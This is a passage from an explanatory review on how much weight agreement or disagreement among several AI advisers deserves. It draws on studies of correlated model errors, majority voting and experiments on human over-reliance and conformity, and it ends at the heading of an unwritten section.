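A split vote keeps its value as evidence because it can only come from questions that the advisers answer independently. A unanimous vote can also come from questions on which they act as one. It is slightly weaker evidence with five advisers than with three, because five independent advisers rarely all agree, so a 5–0 vote is more likely than a 3–0 vote to come from the questions on which they act as one. Real models don't divide questions this neatly, and a dissenting vote isn't good news in general. But Sasahara and colleagues cite related work on a "paradox of unanimity", in which the possibility of a shared failure makes overwhelming agreement less reassuring.

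Shared errors also make it hard for a vote to beat the best model on the panel. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible trio from 30 models on hard academic questions. The majority beat the best member in only 10% of trios, or 19% when Kim used separate questions to identify the best member. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote falls short partly because weaker models can outvote a strong one.

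However, a user who doesn't know which model is best would have done better, on average, with the panel than by picking a judge at random. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, compared with 72% for the panel.

When every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted less than half as many shared failures, so pairwise figures can understate how often every model in a large panel is wrong.

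Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong. But when the models had to answer 79 of these questions without seeing the options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. This is worrying because ordinary users rarely give a chatbot a list of options.

### Do stronger models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even after allowing for company, architecture and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The measure also accounts for the probabilities that models assign to each option.

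Question difficulty could explain part of this. When two strong models both get a question wrong, it usually has an especially tempting wrong option, so they would tend to choose the same wrong answer even if they had little in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, adding an estimate of each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

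Jo and colleagues demonstrate a problem with that result. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, but a correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. If every model in a dataset fails on the same questions, the method classifies those questions as hard and doesn't detect a shared weakness. Jo and colleagues can't say whether the leaderboard models are close to independent or so alike that the method misses their correlation.

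The dispute matters less to someone reading answers from a panel of AI systems, because she usually can't tell which questions are hard for them. If three systems all fail on the hard questions, they will mislead her whichever explanation is correct.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense traps. The pairs that most often failed together were weaker open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and Claude Opus 4.7 had the least typical failures. But the comparison appears to use raw rates of joint failure, and weak models would fail together more often even if their errors were independent. It is still unclear whether the strongest models of 2026 share more errors than weaker ones after adjusting for difficulty.

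A faulty answer key makes every good model look wrong in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that all four tested models were marked wrong on the same six of 46 graduate-level science questions. On one, the official answer was B and every model chose D. The paper lists flawed questions, shared misconceptions and shared training biases among the possible causes. In the numerical-estimation experiment, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions because they may have wrong answer keys, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

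### Repeated samples from one model

Repeated samples from one model share its flaws, so their agreement may add no evidence that the answer is right. If a model is right on 70% of questions and always gives the same answer to the same question, a hundred matching answers still have a 70% chance of being right.

Most models can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and each answer has some chance of being right. If that chance is 80%, a majority vote over several samples removes occasional errors. If it is 40%, the majority is right 35% of the time with three samples and 32% with five, and more samples lower the figure further. Repeated sampling shows which answer the model tends to give, but the user still has to decide whether to trust the model on that question.

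Different models may at least err on different questions. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples of one strong model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar quality. In a test on one benchmark, a panel of three different models beat three samples of the strong one by a modest 2.7 percentage points on average. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

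Repeated samples may be even less informative when a model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of the model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, and found that the models were more likely to repeat a mistake with reasoning on. On a set of hard science questions, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. The difference went the same way in all ten comparisons, across five sets of questions. Voting over samples did not become less useful overall, because reasoning also made the models wrong less often.

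### Equally accurate models that disagree

Model multiplicity means that several models can be equally accurate at a task and still differ in how they work, and often in their answers on individual cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined models that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. A model 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people, and the predictions for 44% depended on which near-equal model was used. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient's result can depend on which of several equally good models a hospital uses.

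When two equally accurate systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time over many such cases, however strongly their errors are correlated. The user therefore can't choose between their answers based on accuracy alone and needs other evidence, such as her own judgement of the case.

How often the two systems disagree determines what their agreement is worth. If each has accuracy a and they disagree in a share d of cases, both are right in a − d/2 of all cases and they agree in 1 − d, so:

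Accuracy when they agree = (a − d/2) ÷ (1 − d)

If two advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree in 42% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. If they disagree in only 20% of cases, their shared answer is right 75% of the time. If they never disagree, it is right 70% of the time and the second adviser adds nothing. A user can record how often two systems disagree without knowing the right answers, but she still needs a separate estimate of their accuracy.

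## Does agreement among AI systems lead people to trust them too much?

The two main experiments on this question both found that people follow AI systems more readily when the systems agree, whether the advice is right or wrong. This alone doesn't prove that the participants trusted the systems too much, because AI systems are usually right more often when they agree.

### One, three or five advisers

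The income task was one of three that Tsuchiya and Baba used. In the second, participants used eight facts, such as age, charge and number of previous offences, to predict whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years. In the third, they saw how a speed-dater had rated a partner and predicted whether the speed-dater would want to meet that partner again. The researchers recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and each made 50 predictions on a single task.

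The first study, with 260 of these people, compared panels of one, three and five AI advisers. Each adviser was a single decision tree from the random forest, and GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each tree's prediction using the three facts that had influenced it most. In a judge-advisor design, participants saw the advisers one after another and ticked the facts each had relied on, to show that they had read its explanation.

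Before any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, mean final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three (p = 0.012). In the dating task, median final accuracy was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three (p = 0.002). The number of advisers had no reliable effect on predictions of reoffending, and five advisers were not reliably better than one in any task.

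The trees were related and appear to have agreed more often than independent advisers. In the income task, final answers matched the majority 97% of the time after unanimous votes, 73% after split votes and 89% overall. These published averages imply that roughly two-thirds of the votes were unanimous, compared with 37% for independent advisers.

People didn't reliably switch more often when the panel was larger. Tsuchiya and Baba counted a switch whenever someone changed to the majority's answer. In the income task, the switch fraction was 0.54 with one adviser, 0.64 with three and 0.60 with five. The differences between unanimous and split votes were much larger.

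### Unanimous and split votes

In the income task with three advisers, the switch fraction was 0.84 after unanimous votes and 0.44 after split votes. People accepted far more right answers from unanimous panels, with a correct switching rate (RAIR) of 0.90, compared with 0.46 for split panels. They also gave up far more of their own right answers when the panel was unanimous, with a correct retention rate (RSR) of 0.21, compared with 0.60 when it was split.

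Subtracting RSR from 1 gives the share of cases in which people switched to a wrong answer, which can then be compared directly with RAIR:

| Task | Vote | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 79% |
| Income | 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 68% |
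| Dating | 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

In every task, a unanimous vote increased switching to wrong answers at least about as much as switching to right ones. The two percentages in each row are also close. Participants were poor at telling when they should concede a disagreement, and a unanimous vote mainly made them concede more often.

In the income task, when participants initially disagreed with the majority, they ended up right 57% of the time after unanimous votes and 51% after split votes. This difference is small, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it is significant. The text reports no significant difference on this measure in any task, but the table marks the income difference as significant at the 5% level.

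Five advisers can also split 4–1 or 3–2:

| Task | Vote | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5–0 | 99% | 80% |
| Income | 4–1 | 80% | 49% |
| Income | 3–2 | 31% | 32% |
| Reoffending | 5–0 | 68% | 42% |
| Reoffending | 4–1 | 35% | 50% |
| Reoffending | 3–2 | 22% | 16% |
| Dating | 5–0 | 63% | 56% |
| Dating | 4–1 | 43% | 38% |
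| Dating | 3–2 | 24% | 33% |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenting adviser reduces the pressure to conform. People switched less often after a 4–1 vote than after a 5–0 vote in two of the tasks, with the switch fraction falling from 0.67 to 0.38 for reoffending and from 0.65 to 0.42 for dating. The fall in the income task, from 0.88 to 0.74, was not reliable. The evidence that a dissenter helps people keep right answers is weaker, because RSR did not differ reliably between 5–0 and 4–1 votes in any task.

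The figures for wrong majorities also come from few cases. When five advisers were unanimous about reoffending, RSR averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.50, about the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1. Nearly everyone must have scored either 0 or 1, as happens when most people see only one or two such cases.

A 3–2 vote had little influence. In all three tasks, participants became more accurate after seeing a 4–1 vote, but their accuracy did not change reliably after a 3–2 vote. If advisers err independently, a 3–2 vote is as good evidence as a 2–1 vote, yet people switched less after 3–2 votes than after 2–1 votes in every task (0.30 against 0.44 for income). The researchers attributed this to confusion, but they did not test the difference directly, and different people saw each panel size.

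Agreement also affected participants' confidence, which they rated from 0 to 6. In the income task with three advisers, average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after unanimous votes and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split votes. Tsuchiya and Baba write that even one dissenting opinion can make people more cautious. Their results support this for 2–1 votes but not for 4–1 votes, after which average confidence rose slightly, though not reliably.

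### Did people follow unanimous panels too much?

Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as overreliance, which is accurate if overreliance means following wrong advice. In the income task, participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 79% of the time when all three advisers contradicted them.

But a sensible policy can produce a very low RSR, just as a radiologist who weighs an AI correctly still does worse on the cancers it misses. Suppose a participant is right 64% of the time and three independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, all contradict her. The advisers are then right 88% of the time, so she should always switch to their answer, which gives her an RSR of zero.

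Agreement among the actual trees deserved less deference than agreement among independent advisers, because the trees were related. If two-thirds of the votes on income were unanimous, and the majority was right in 50% to 70% of the rest, then unanimous votes were right about 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 93% for independent advisers.

Even 77% to 80% overstates the panel's accuracy in the cases that matter here, where participants initially disagreed with a unanimous vote, because they already agreed with most unanimous votes. In the income cases where they disagreed, participants switched 84% of the time, and their final answers were right 57% of the time. Switching in the other 16% as well could have changed their accuracy by at most 16 points either way, so the unanimous panel was right in 41% to 73% of these cases. The same calculation for five advisers gives a range of 44% to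 68%.

Both ranges include 50%, where following the panel is no better than ignoring it. We therefore can't tell from the published averages whether participants in the income task followed unanimous panels too much, too little or about the right amount. With three advisers, participants' accuracy on unanimous income cases did not change reliably after the advice. It rose in the other two tasks, so the advice helped on balance there, even though people gave up some right answers. Tsuchiya and Baba acknowledge this and explain that unanimous advisers outperformed the participants.

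The researchers also did not assign agreement at random, and the trees probably tended to agree on the clearer profiles. In the income task with three advisers, participants were already more confident on the unanimous cases before they saw any advice (3.90 against 3.47). Some of the difference in their behaviour may therefore come from the cases themselves rather than the advisers' agreement.

### When agreement says nothing about accuracy

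Mishra and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing cases in which agreement was worthless as evidence. Their 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, each judged whether the asking prices in 16 German listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had supplied the right answers. GPT-5.1 assessed every listing in three separate calls, once from the photographs, once from the technical specifications and once from both.

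All participants saw the overall verdict from the third call, and half also saw the two component verdicts. The researchers selected the listings so that the overall verdict was right in exactly 75% of cases both when the components agreed and when they conflicted.

| Listings | Response to the overall verdict | Components hidden | Components shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Followed it when right | 69.8% | 74.7% |
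| All | Overrode it when wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Components agreed | Followed it when right | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Components agreed | Overrode it when wrong | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Components conflicted | Followed it when right | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Components conflicted | Overrode it when wrong | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The whole effect came from listings on which the components agreed, where people who could see the agreement caught a third fewer of the AI's errors. Seeing the components disagree had almost no effect, even though on a yes-or-no question any disagreement means that one component contradicts the overall verdict.

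Mishra and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They expected the component verdicts to help most when the verdicts conflicted, because people would take the conflict as a warning to look more closely.

Unlike the panel experiment, this experiment showed the same listings with and without the component verdicts, which allows a direct comparison. For the panels, the switch fraction with a single adviser can serve as a rough baseline. The switch fraction was 0.20 to 0.30 above that baseline after a unanimous vote of three and only 0.05 to 0.10 below it after a split vote. This comparison is loose because the people and the mix of cases differ, but here too agreement seems to increase reliance on the advice more than a split reduces it.

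On average, participants trusted the car-pricing AI too little. They overrode 30.5% of its verdicts, and more than two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. The experimental groups' accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, but they would have scored 75% by following every verdict.

Visible agreement raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the listings where it appeared. People caught fewer errors on these listings, but accuracy still rose because they also accepted more correct verdicts, which were three times as common as wrong ones. Across all listings, showing the components raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

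The experiment has several limits as a test of over-reliance:

- Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative. Nobody told them, and they received no feedback from which to learn it. Agreement usually does carry some information, so it was reasonable to expect that it would here. The results show how strongly agreement moves people, but they can't show that people overvalue it where it has some value.
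- The component verdicts came from one model, under labels that presented them as photograph-based and specification-based evaluations. People may respond differently to what look like separate advisers.
- Participants gave no first answer, so some who "followed" a verdict would have reached it on their own, although this should affect the groups with and without the component verdicts equally.
- The pool held only eight listings on which the components agreed and the overall verdict was wrong, so the fall from 37.5% to 25.0% might not hold for other cars.

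It is also unclear why participants did not respond to conflict between the assessments. The photograph-based assessment tended to find prices reasonable, so participants may have learned to expect it to disagree with the other assessment. The researchers did not record whether participants looked at the component verdicts on each listing, and some may have missed the conflict.

### Counting related answers as independent

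People can also overvalue agreement by treating answers that share a source or a flaw as independent evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann demonstrated it in a laboratory experiment published in 2019. Participants estimated an unknown number from several reports, some of which partly repeated the same information, and many of them failed to allow for the repetition.

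An invented example shows how the error works. Four sources estimate the value of a car. Source A's estimate is $16,000, and those of B, C and D are $10,000 each. A buyer sees A's estimate directly, but the other three pass through separate go-betweens, who each average the estimate they receive with A's and give her the result. She therefore sees one estimate of $16,000 and three of $13,000.

If she averages the four reports, she gets $13,750. But A's figure is in all of them, so it gets 62.5% of the weight. To weight the sources equally, she has to work backwards from the three mixed reports to the original $10,000 figures, which gives an average of $11,500. She knows exactly how the go-betweens produced their reports and has all the numbers she needs, so she goes wrong only if she averages the reports without making this correction.

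Mishra and colleagues cite a related experiment, also from 2019, by Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil. Participants treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after being told to count only independent support.

A user who compares AI systems has a harder job than the car buyer because she can't see what the systems have in common. The answers in both experiments were related, and people who assumed the answers were independent would respond to agreement much as the participants did.

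But other explanations fit equally well, because neither experiment varied how closely the advisers were related. A direct test would show two groups the same unanimous votes, tell one group that the advisers were unrelated systems and the other that they were copies of one model, and measure whether the second group gave the agreement less weight. Mishra and colleagues recommend that future experiments vary the independence of the sources. The closest existing evidence on AI advice concerns overlap between the AI and its user, rather than between advisers. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of what the radiologists had already seen in the same X-ray.

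### Informational and normative conformity

Social psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which a person takes a group's answer as evidence about what is true, from normative conformity, in which the person goes along to fit in or avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. In Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, a group unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer to a simple visual question, and participants repeated it on 37% of trials on average.

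Telling people that the advisers on a panel have the same flaws may make them less likely to follow it if they had taken its agreement as good evidence, but would do little for those who simply feel awkward about being the only one to disagree.

It is unclear whether machines can create normative pressure. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) summarises mixed results from experiments with robots. One repeat of Asch's experiment, using a group of robots, found no significant conformity. A later experiment with a different set-up did find it, and in another, children conformed to the robots while adults tended to resist.

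Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, looked for both kinds of conformity in conversations with chatbots. About 90 people discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. Each participant talked to one, three or five AI agents, which agreed with them on one question and disagreed on the other. A single agent gave all the scripted arguments, while groups of three or five divided the same arguments among themselves, so participants who talked to more agents did not hear more arguments.

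Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after talking to the agents. When the agents disagreed with them, people who talked to three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who talked to one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not produce a larger shift than three, and more people in the five-agent group moved further from the agents' position. The extra agents made a reliable difference to opinions about video games but not about self-driving cars.

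When the agents took the participant's side, opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points in the five-agent group, 0.25 in the one-agent group and 0.13 in the three-agent group. Only the difference between the five-agent and three-agent groups was reliable. The shift did not increase steadily with the number of agents, as one would expect if each extra agent added pressure. With about 30 people per group, some of the pattern may be noise. Participants in the five-agent group were also younger, with an average age of 32 compared with 38 to 39 in the other groups, and Song and colleagues report that younger participants were easier to influence.

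Participants who talked to several agents reported stronger social influence, especially normative influence, and some of their comments expressed a wish to belong to the group. Tsuchiya and Baba interpret the experiment as evidence that people do not treat agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability, and present their own results as a counterexample. The two findings are compatible. Whether society should allow self-driving cars is partly a question of values, so agreement among agents is weak evidence about it. A person's income is a matter of fact, which several advisers might help to find.

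Tsuchiya and Baba offer little evidence about participants' motives. After the task, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 6 how much pressure they had felt from the AI. The average ratings for panels of three and five advisers were between 1.1 and 1.6, not reliably higher than for a single adviser.

The researchers then checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI more intelligent than themselves, also switched more often. Only three of the twelve correlations for panels were significant, one for pressure and two for intelligence. One of the two intelligence correlations is listed under the three-adviser income group in the text but under the five-adviser group in the table. Even the significant correlations don't show which caused which, since someone who has just switched many times may conclude that the AI is clever.

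In their comments, participants described different motives for following the advisers. One person in the dating task felt obliged to go along when the advisers formed a majority. Another, in the income task, treated the advice as a majority vote and changed answers accordingly, which is closer to calculation than to conformity.

Tsuchiya and Baba also argue that participants weren't simply counting votes, because accuracy would then have kept rising with panel size. That argument is weak, because two more trees from the same forest add little to the first three, even for someone who counts votes perfectly.

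If people conform to AI panels for social reasons, advisers that seem more human should have more influence. The researchers tested this with the remaining 88 participants, who saw panels of three advisers with photographs of faces, names and a conversational tone. In a separate check, 61 other people found these advisers more human. Neither accuracy nor reliance differed reliably between these panels and the plain panels of three. The switch fraction was 0.63 with human-like advisers and 0.64 without them in the income task, 0.41 and 0.40 for reoffending, and 0.52 and 0.45 for dating.

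The study had only about 30 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Averages can also hide individual reactions. In the income task, for example, people who felt more pressure from the human-like panel switched more often, and one of them complained that the third adviser, William, "felt a bit pushy".

Sasaki and Inaba tested a subtler kind of agreement, in which the participant watches one AI convince another. They assigned 480 people to four groups, all of which chatted with an AI that argued for healthier eating. In three of the groups, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and at first raised doubts. Yuu accepted the argument in the third of five turns in two of these groups, but never accepted it in the other. Participants in the group where Yuu stayed unconvinced, and in one of the groups where it was convinced, first had a friendly chat with it about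 everyday habits.

Participants changed their attitudes more when Yuu accepted the argument than when it did not, and most when they had chatted with it beforehand. They also became more accepting at the moment Yuu agreed.

The researchers attribute this to conformity. But Yuu's replies may also have persuaded participants by argument, by raising doubts they shared and showing how to answer them. Before the conversation, every participant also practised judging whether Yuu had been persuaded, which may have led them to watch for it to change its mind. Yuu's agreement was not independent evidence that the advice was good, because GPT-4.1 wrote the lines for both AIs and the researchers had instructed it when to give in.

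## What do people do when AI systems disagree?

When two AI advisers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. A user who sees the conflict may go back to the case, work out which answer is wrong and reject it. Or she may trust the advisers less without learning which one made the mistake.

To tell these responses apart, researchers have to compare how often people follow an AI when it is right and when it is wrong. People should abandon wrong advice much more often than right advice if disagreement helps them find errors, but abandon both about equally often if disagreement only lowers their trust.

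### Second opinions on film reviews

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence, from three preregistered experiments with paid online workers. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, and the reviewer's star rating determined the right answer. Participants saw an AI's verdict beside each review. The researchers had trained this AI on other film reviews, and it was right on 15 of the 20.

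The first experiment had 428 participants. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other three groups also saw a second opinion from a "peer", an online worker who had judged the same reviews earlier without AI. The researchers chose three sets of peers from 34 such workers, one set for each of these groups: the three who agreed with the AI most often (77% of the time), three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least (30%).

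Participants saw the AI's verdict before giving any answer, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. Lu and colleagues instead measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that participants matched, and under-reliance as the share of its right verdicts that they rejected.

All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and both effects were largest with the peers who agreed with the AI least. With the peers who agreed most, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

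Participants took longer per review when their peers agreed with the AI half the time or less. Those whose peers agreed with the AI least often were also more confident in their right answers than people who saw only the AI. Confidence in wrong answers did not differ reliably between any two groups.

The results call for caution for two reasons. The main statistical tests treated all 8,560 decisions as independent, although each participant made 20 of them, so the differences look more certain than they are. Participants also spent only about 5 to 8 seconds on each review. Most people need over a minute to read a review of that length (280 to 300 words), so many participants must have skimmed the reviews or skipped straight to the advice.

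### How a dissenting adviser can cancel its own benefit

The second opinions reduced over-reliance by 12 percentage points and increased under-reliance by only 6, but errors rose overall because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Over 20 reviews, the average participant avoided 0.6 errors (12% of the 5 reviews the AI got wrong) and made 0.9 new ones (6% of the 15 it got right). With the same changes in behaviour, the second opinions would have had no net effect on errors if the AI had been right about 66% of the time, and would have reduced errors if it had been less accurate. Lu and colleagues likewise suggest that constant second opinions are more likely to reduce accuracy when the AI is more accurate.

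They also found that disagreement with a right AI was a large part of the problem. The agreement rates they report make it possible to work out how often each set of peers contradicted the AI, and how often the peers were right when they did:

| Peers' agreement with the AI | Peers' own accuracy | Contradicted a right AI (15 reviews) | Contradicted a wrong AI (5 reviews) | Peer right when contradicting |
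|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 43% |
| Medium | 52% | 7.3 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Low | 42% | 10.3 | 3.7 | 26% |

Even the most agreeable peers contradicted the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Contradictions from the other peers barely indicated an error. The AI was wrong on 26% or 27% of the reviews where one of these peers contradicted it, compared with 25% of all reviews.

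Switching to a peer's answer without knowing who is right can make a reader less accurate. Suppose she follows the AI unless a peer contradicts it, and then switches at random half the time. With the AI alone, she gets 15 of the 20 reviews right. If the peer contradicts the AI on 3 reviews where it is right and 2 where it is wrong, roughly as the most agreeable peers did, she loses 1.5 right answers on average and corrects 1 wrong one, for a total of 14.5. If the peer contradicts the AI on 10 reviews where it is right and 4 where it is wrong, she loses 5 and corrects 2, for a total of 12.

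The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no question. When two advisers agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree:

Second adviser's accuracy − main adviser's accuracy = (disagreements the second adviser wins − disagreements it loses) ÷ all cases

Suppose a reader usually follows the main adviser but sometimes switches to the second when the two disagree. If the reader switches equally often whichever adviser is right, the second adviser helps only if it is more accurate than the main one. A less accurate second adviser can help only if the reader can tell to some extent when it is right.

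Participants showed little sign of being able to do this. Lu and colleagues fitted a statistical model of whether participants matched the AI on each review, allowing for differences between people and between reviews. In this model, a contradiction from one of the most agreeable peers reduced a typical person's chance of matching the AI on a typical review from 87% to 67% when the AI was right, and from 79% to 55% when it was wrong. The odds fell by about 70% in both cases.

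Over-reliance fell by twice as much as under-reliance rose, partly because these peers contradicted 40% of the AI's wrong verdicts and only 18% of its right ones. This selectivity came largely from the peers rather than from the participants.

Surprisingly, participants whose peer agreed with the AI were no more likely to match its verdicts than people who saw the AI alone, and they were less likely to match them when the AI was wrong. In the panel and car-price experiments, by contrast, agreement made people follow the advice more. Participants here already matched most of the AI's verdicts, which left less room for an increase. They may also have trusted the AI less throughout because they had seen peers contradict it on other reviews.

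### When the second opinion comes from another AI

In the second experiment, 516 new participants judged the same reviews with the same main AI. A control group saw no second opinions. The other four groups saw second opinions from either the most or the least agreeable peers, and the researchers told them these came from either another online worker or another AI trained with a different algorithm.

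All four groups relied on the main AI less than the control group did and rejected more of its correct verdicts. Over-reliance fell in every group except the one whose second opinions usually agreed with the main AI and were attributed to another AI. That group was also less accurate than the control group, as was the group whose second opinions usually disagreed with the main AI and were attributed to a "worker". The stated source of the second opinions made no reliable difference overall.

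Participants whose second AI usually agreed with the main one were closest to someone comparing two good chatbots. In the experiment's statistical model, a typical participant matched a right verdict from the main AI 85% of the time with no second opinion, 78% when the second AI agreed and 77% when it disagreed. Seeing a second verdict reduced reliance on the main AI by almost the same amount whether the two AIs agreed or not. That looks much more like a general loss of trust than a search for errors. But some of the models' estimates are strange, so it would be unwise to put much weight on any single figure. One estimate suggests that agreement from a second AI that usually disagreed made people less likely to match right verdicts than its disagreement did.

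Human workers produced all the second opinions labeled "AI", so the experiment also tests only the effect of the label. The workers who agreed most with the main AI repeated 60% of its errors. A real second AI might repeat more, since AI systems often make the same mistakes, and it would then give no warning in many of the cases where one would help. Lu and colleagues suspect that a second adviser who agrees with the AI's errors and disputes some of its right answers would be unlikely to help, even if the two often agreed overall.

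### Second opinions on request

If contradicting the AI does harm when the AI is right, one remedy is to show second opinions only when people ask for them. The third experiment had 336 participants. Two groups could press a button to see a peer's verdict on any review, and a control group had no button. The peers usually agreed with the AI in one group and usually disagreed with it in the other.

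Both groups with the button rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts than the control group did. Neither over-reliance nor accuracy changed reliably. This is the experiment's only fully randomised comparison, and it shows no benefit from offering second opinions on request.

Only 31 people in the high-agreement group (34%) and 44 in the low-agreement group (39%) ever pressed the button. Those who did pressed it slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right (51% against 47% of reviews in the high-agreement group, and 43% against 37% in the low-agreement group). The difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.086). If it is real, people have a slight sense of when the AI is wrong.

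Lu and colleagues then paired each person who had asked at least once with someone in the control group who was similar in characteristics such as age, education, programming knowledge and score on a short reasoning test. Among the 31 pairs from the high-agreement group, over-reliance was 47% for people who had asked and 61% for their matches. Under-reliance was not reliably higher for those who had asked. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 44 pairs from the low-agreement group, people who had asked over-relied less but under-relied more than their matches.

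The high-agreement result is the most encouraging in the three experiments, but the people who asked for second opinions chose to do so. They had less education and less programming knowledge than those who never asked, and matching can adjust only for measured traits like these. Someone who bothers to ask for a second opinion may also read the reviews more carefully, and would then catch more of the AI's errors even without one. It would be fairest to compare the people who asked with members of the control group who would have asked, but nobody knows which members those are.

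A stronger test would offer everyone the button and, after each request, decide at random whether to show the second opinion. The comparison would then include only people who had asked for one.

### Conflicting passages from one model

The film-review participants saw only verdicts, without reasons. Language models usually give reasons too, which might help a reader judge which answer is wrong. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages answering the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?" Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers generated the passages with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and edited them to differ in the main answer and its supporting details. Participants knew that a single AI assistant had written all the passages.

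Participants answered the question themselves, read the passages and then took a three-question test on them. They also rated the AI's ability, and those whose passages conflicted rated it lower, which was reasonable because the model had given two incompatible answers.

The researchers also recorded whether people whose first answer differed from the majority of the passages switched to it. Among people who read three passages, the results were:

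| Passages | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 11 of 12 (92%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A conflicting passage made people more willing to keep their own answer, but by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. The groups were small, particularly for wrong majorities, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

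Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that conflict helped people understand the passages. In their statistical analysis, inconsistency raised test scores by 0.13 standard deviations. The improvement appeared for people with two passages but not for people with three.

Participants' comments suggest a reason for this difference. One person with three passages felt confident because Germany "came out twice". People with two conflicting passages had no majority to follow, and one wrote that the different answers "made me think more about what the text was saying".

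The evidence for better comprehension is weaker than the evidence for lower trust. Average test scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and the improvement appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. But that share determines whether the passages conflict, since they agree if all or none of them are right and conflict otherwise. A statistical model therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the share that were right.

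The "comprehension" measure also seems to have tested whether people knew the true answer. People who had read only correct passages scored much higher on the question about the main answer, even though someone who reads a passage that wrongly says Germany has the most laureates, and reports that claim accurately, has understood the passage.

Lee and colleagues also used their data to simulate models of different accuracy. Reading two passages improved test scores at every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, and the improvement grew with accuracy. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, two of its passages conflict only about 4% of the time, so conflict can hardly explain why the improvement was greatest at that level. Reading the same facts twice might explain it. Also, only 18 people read two correct passages, and they may just have been better at the test.

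Some participants resolved the conflict by choosing the passage that seemed more fluent or logical, or the one that fitted what they already believed. These criteria have little to do with accuracy, so a disagreement can make readers think harder and still leave them with the wrong answer.

### Ten responses to one prompt

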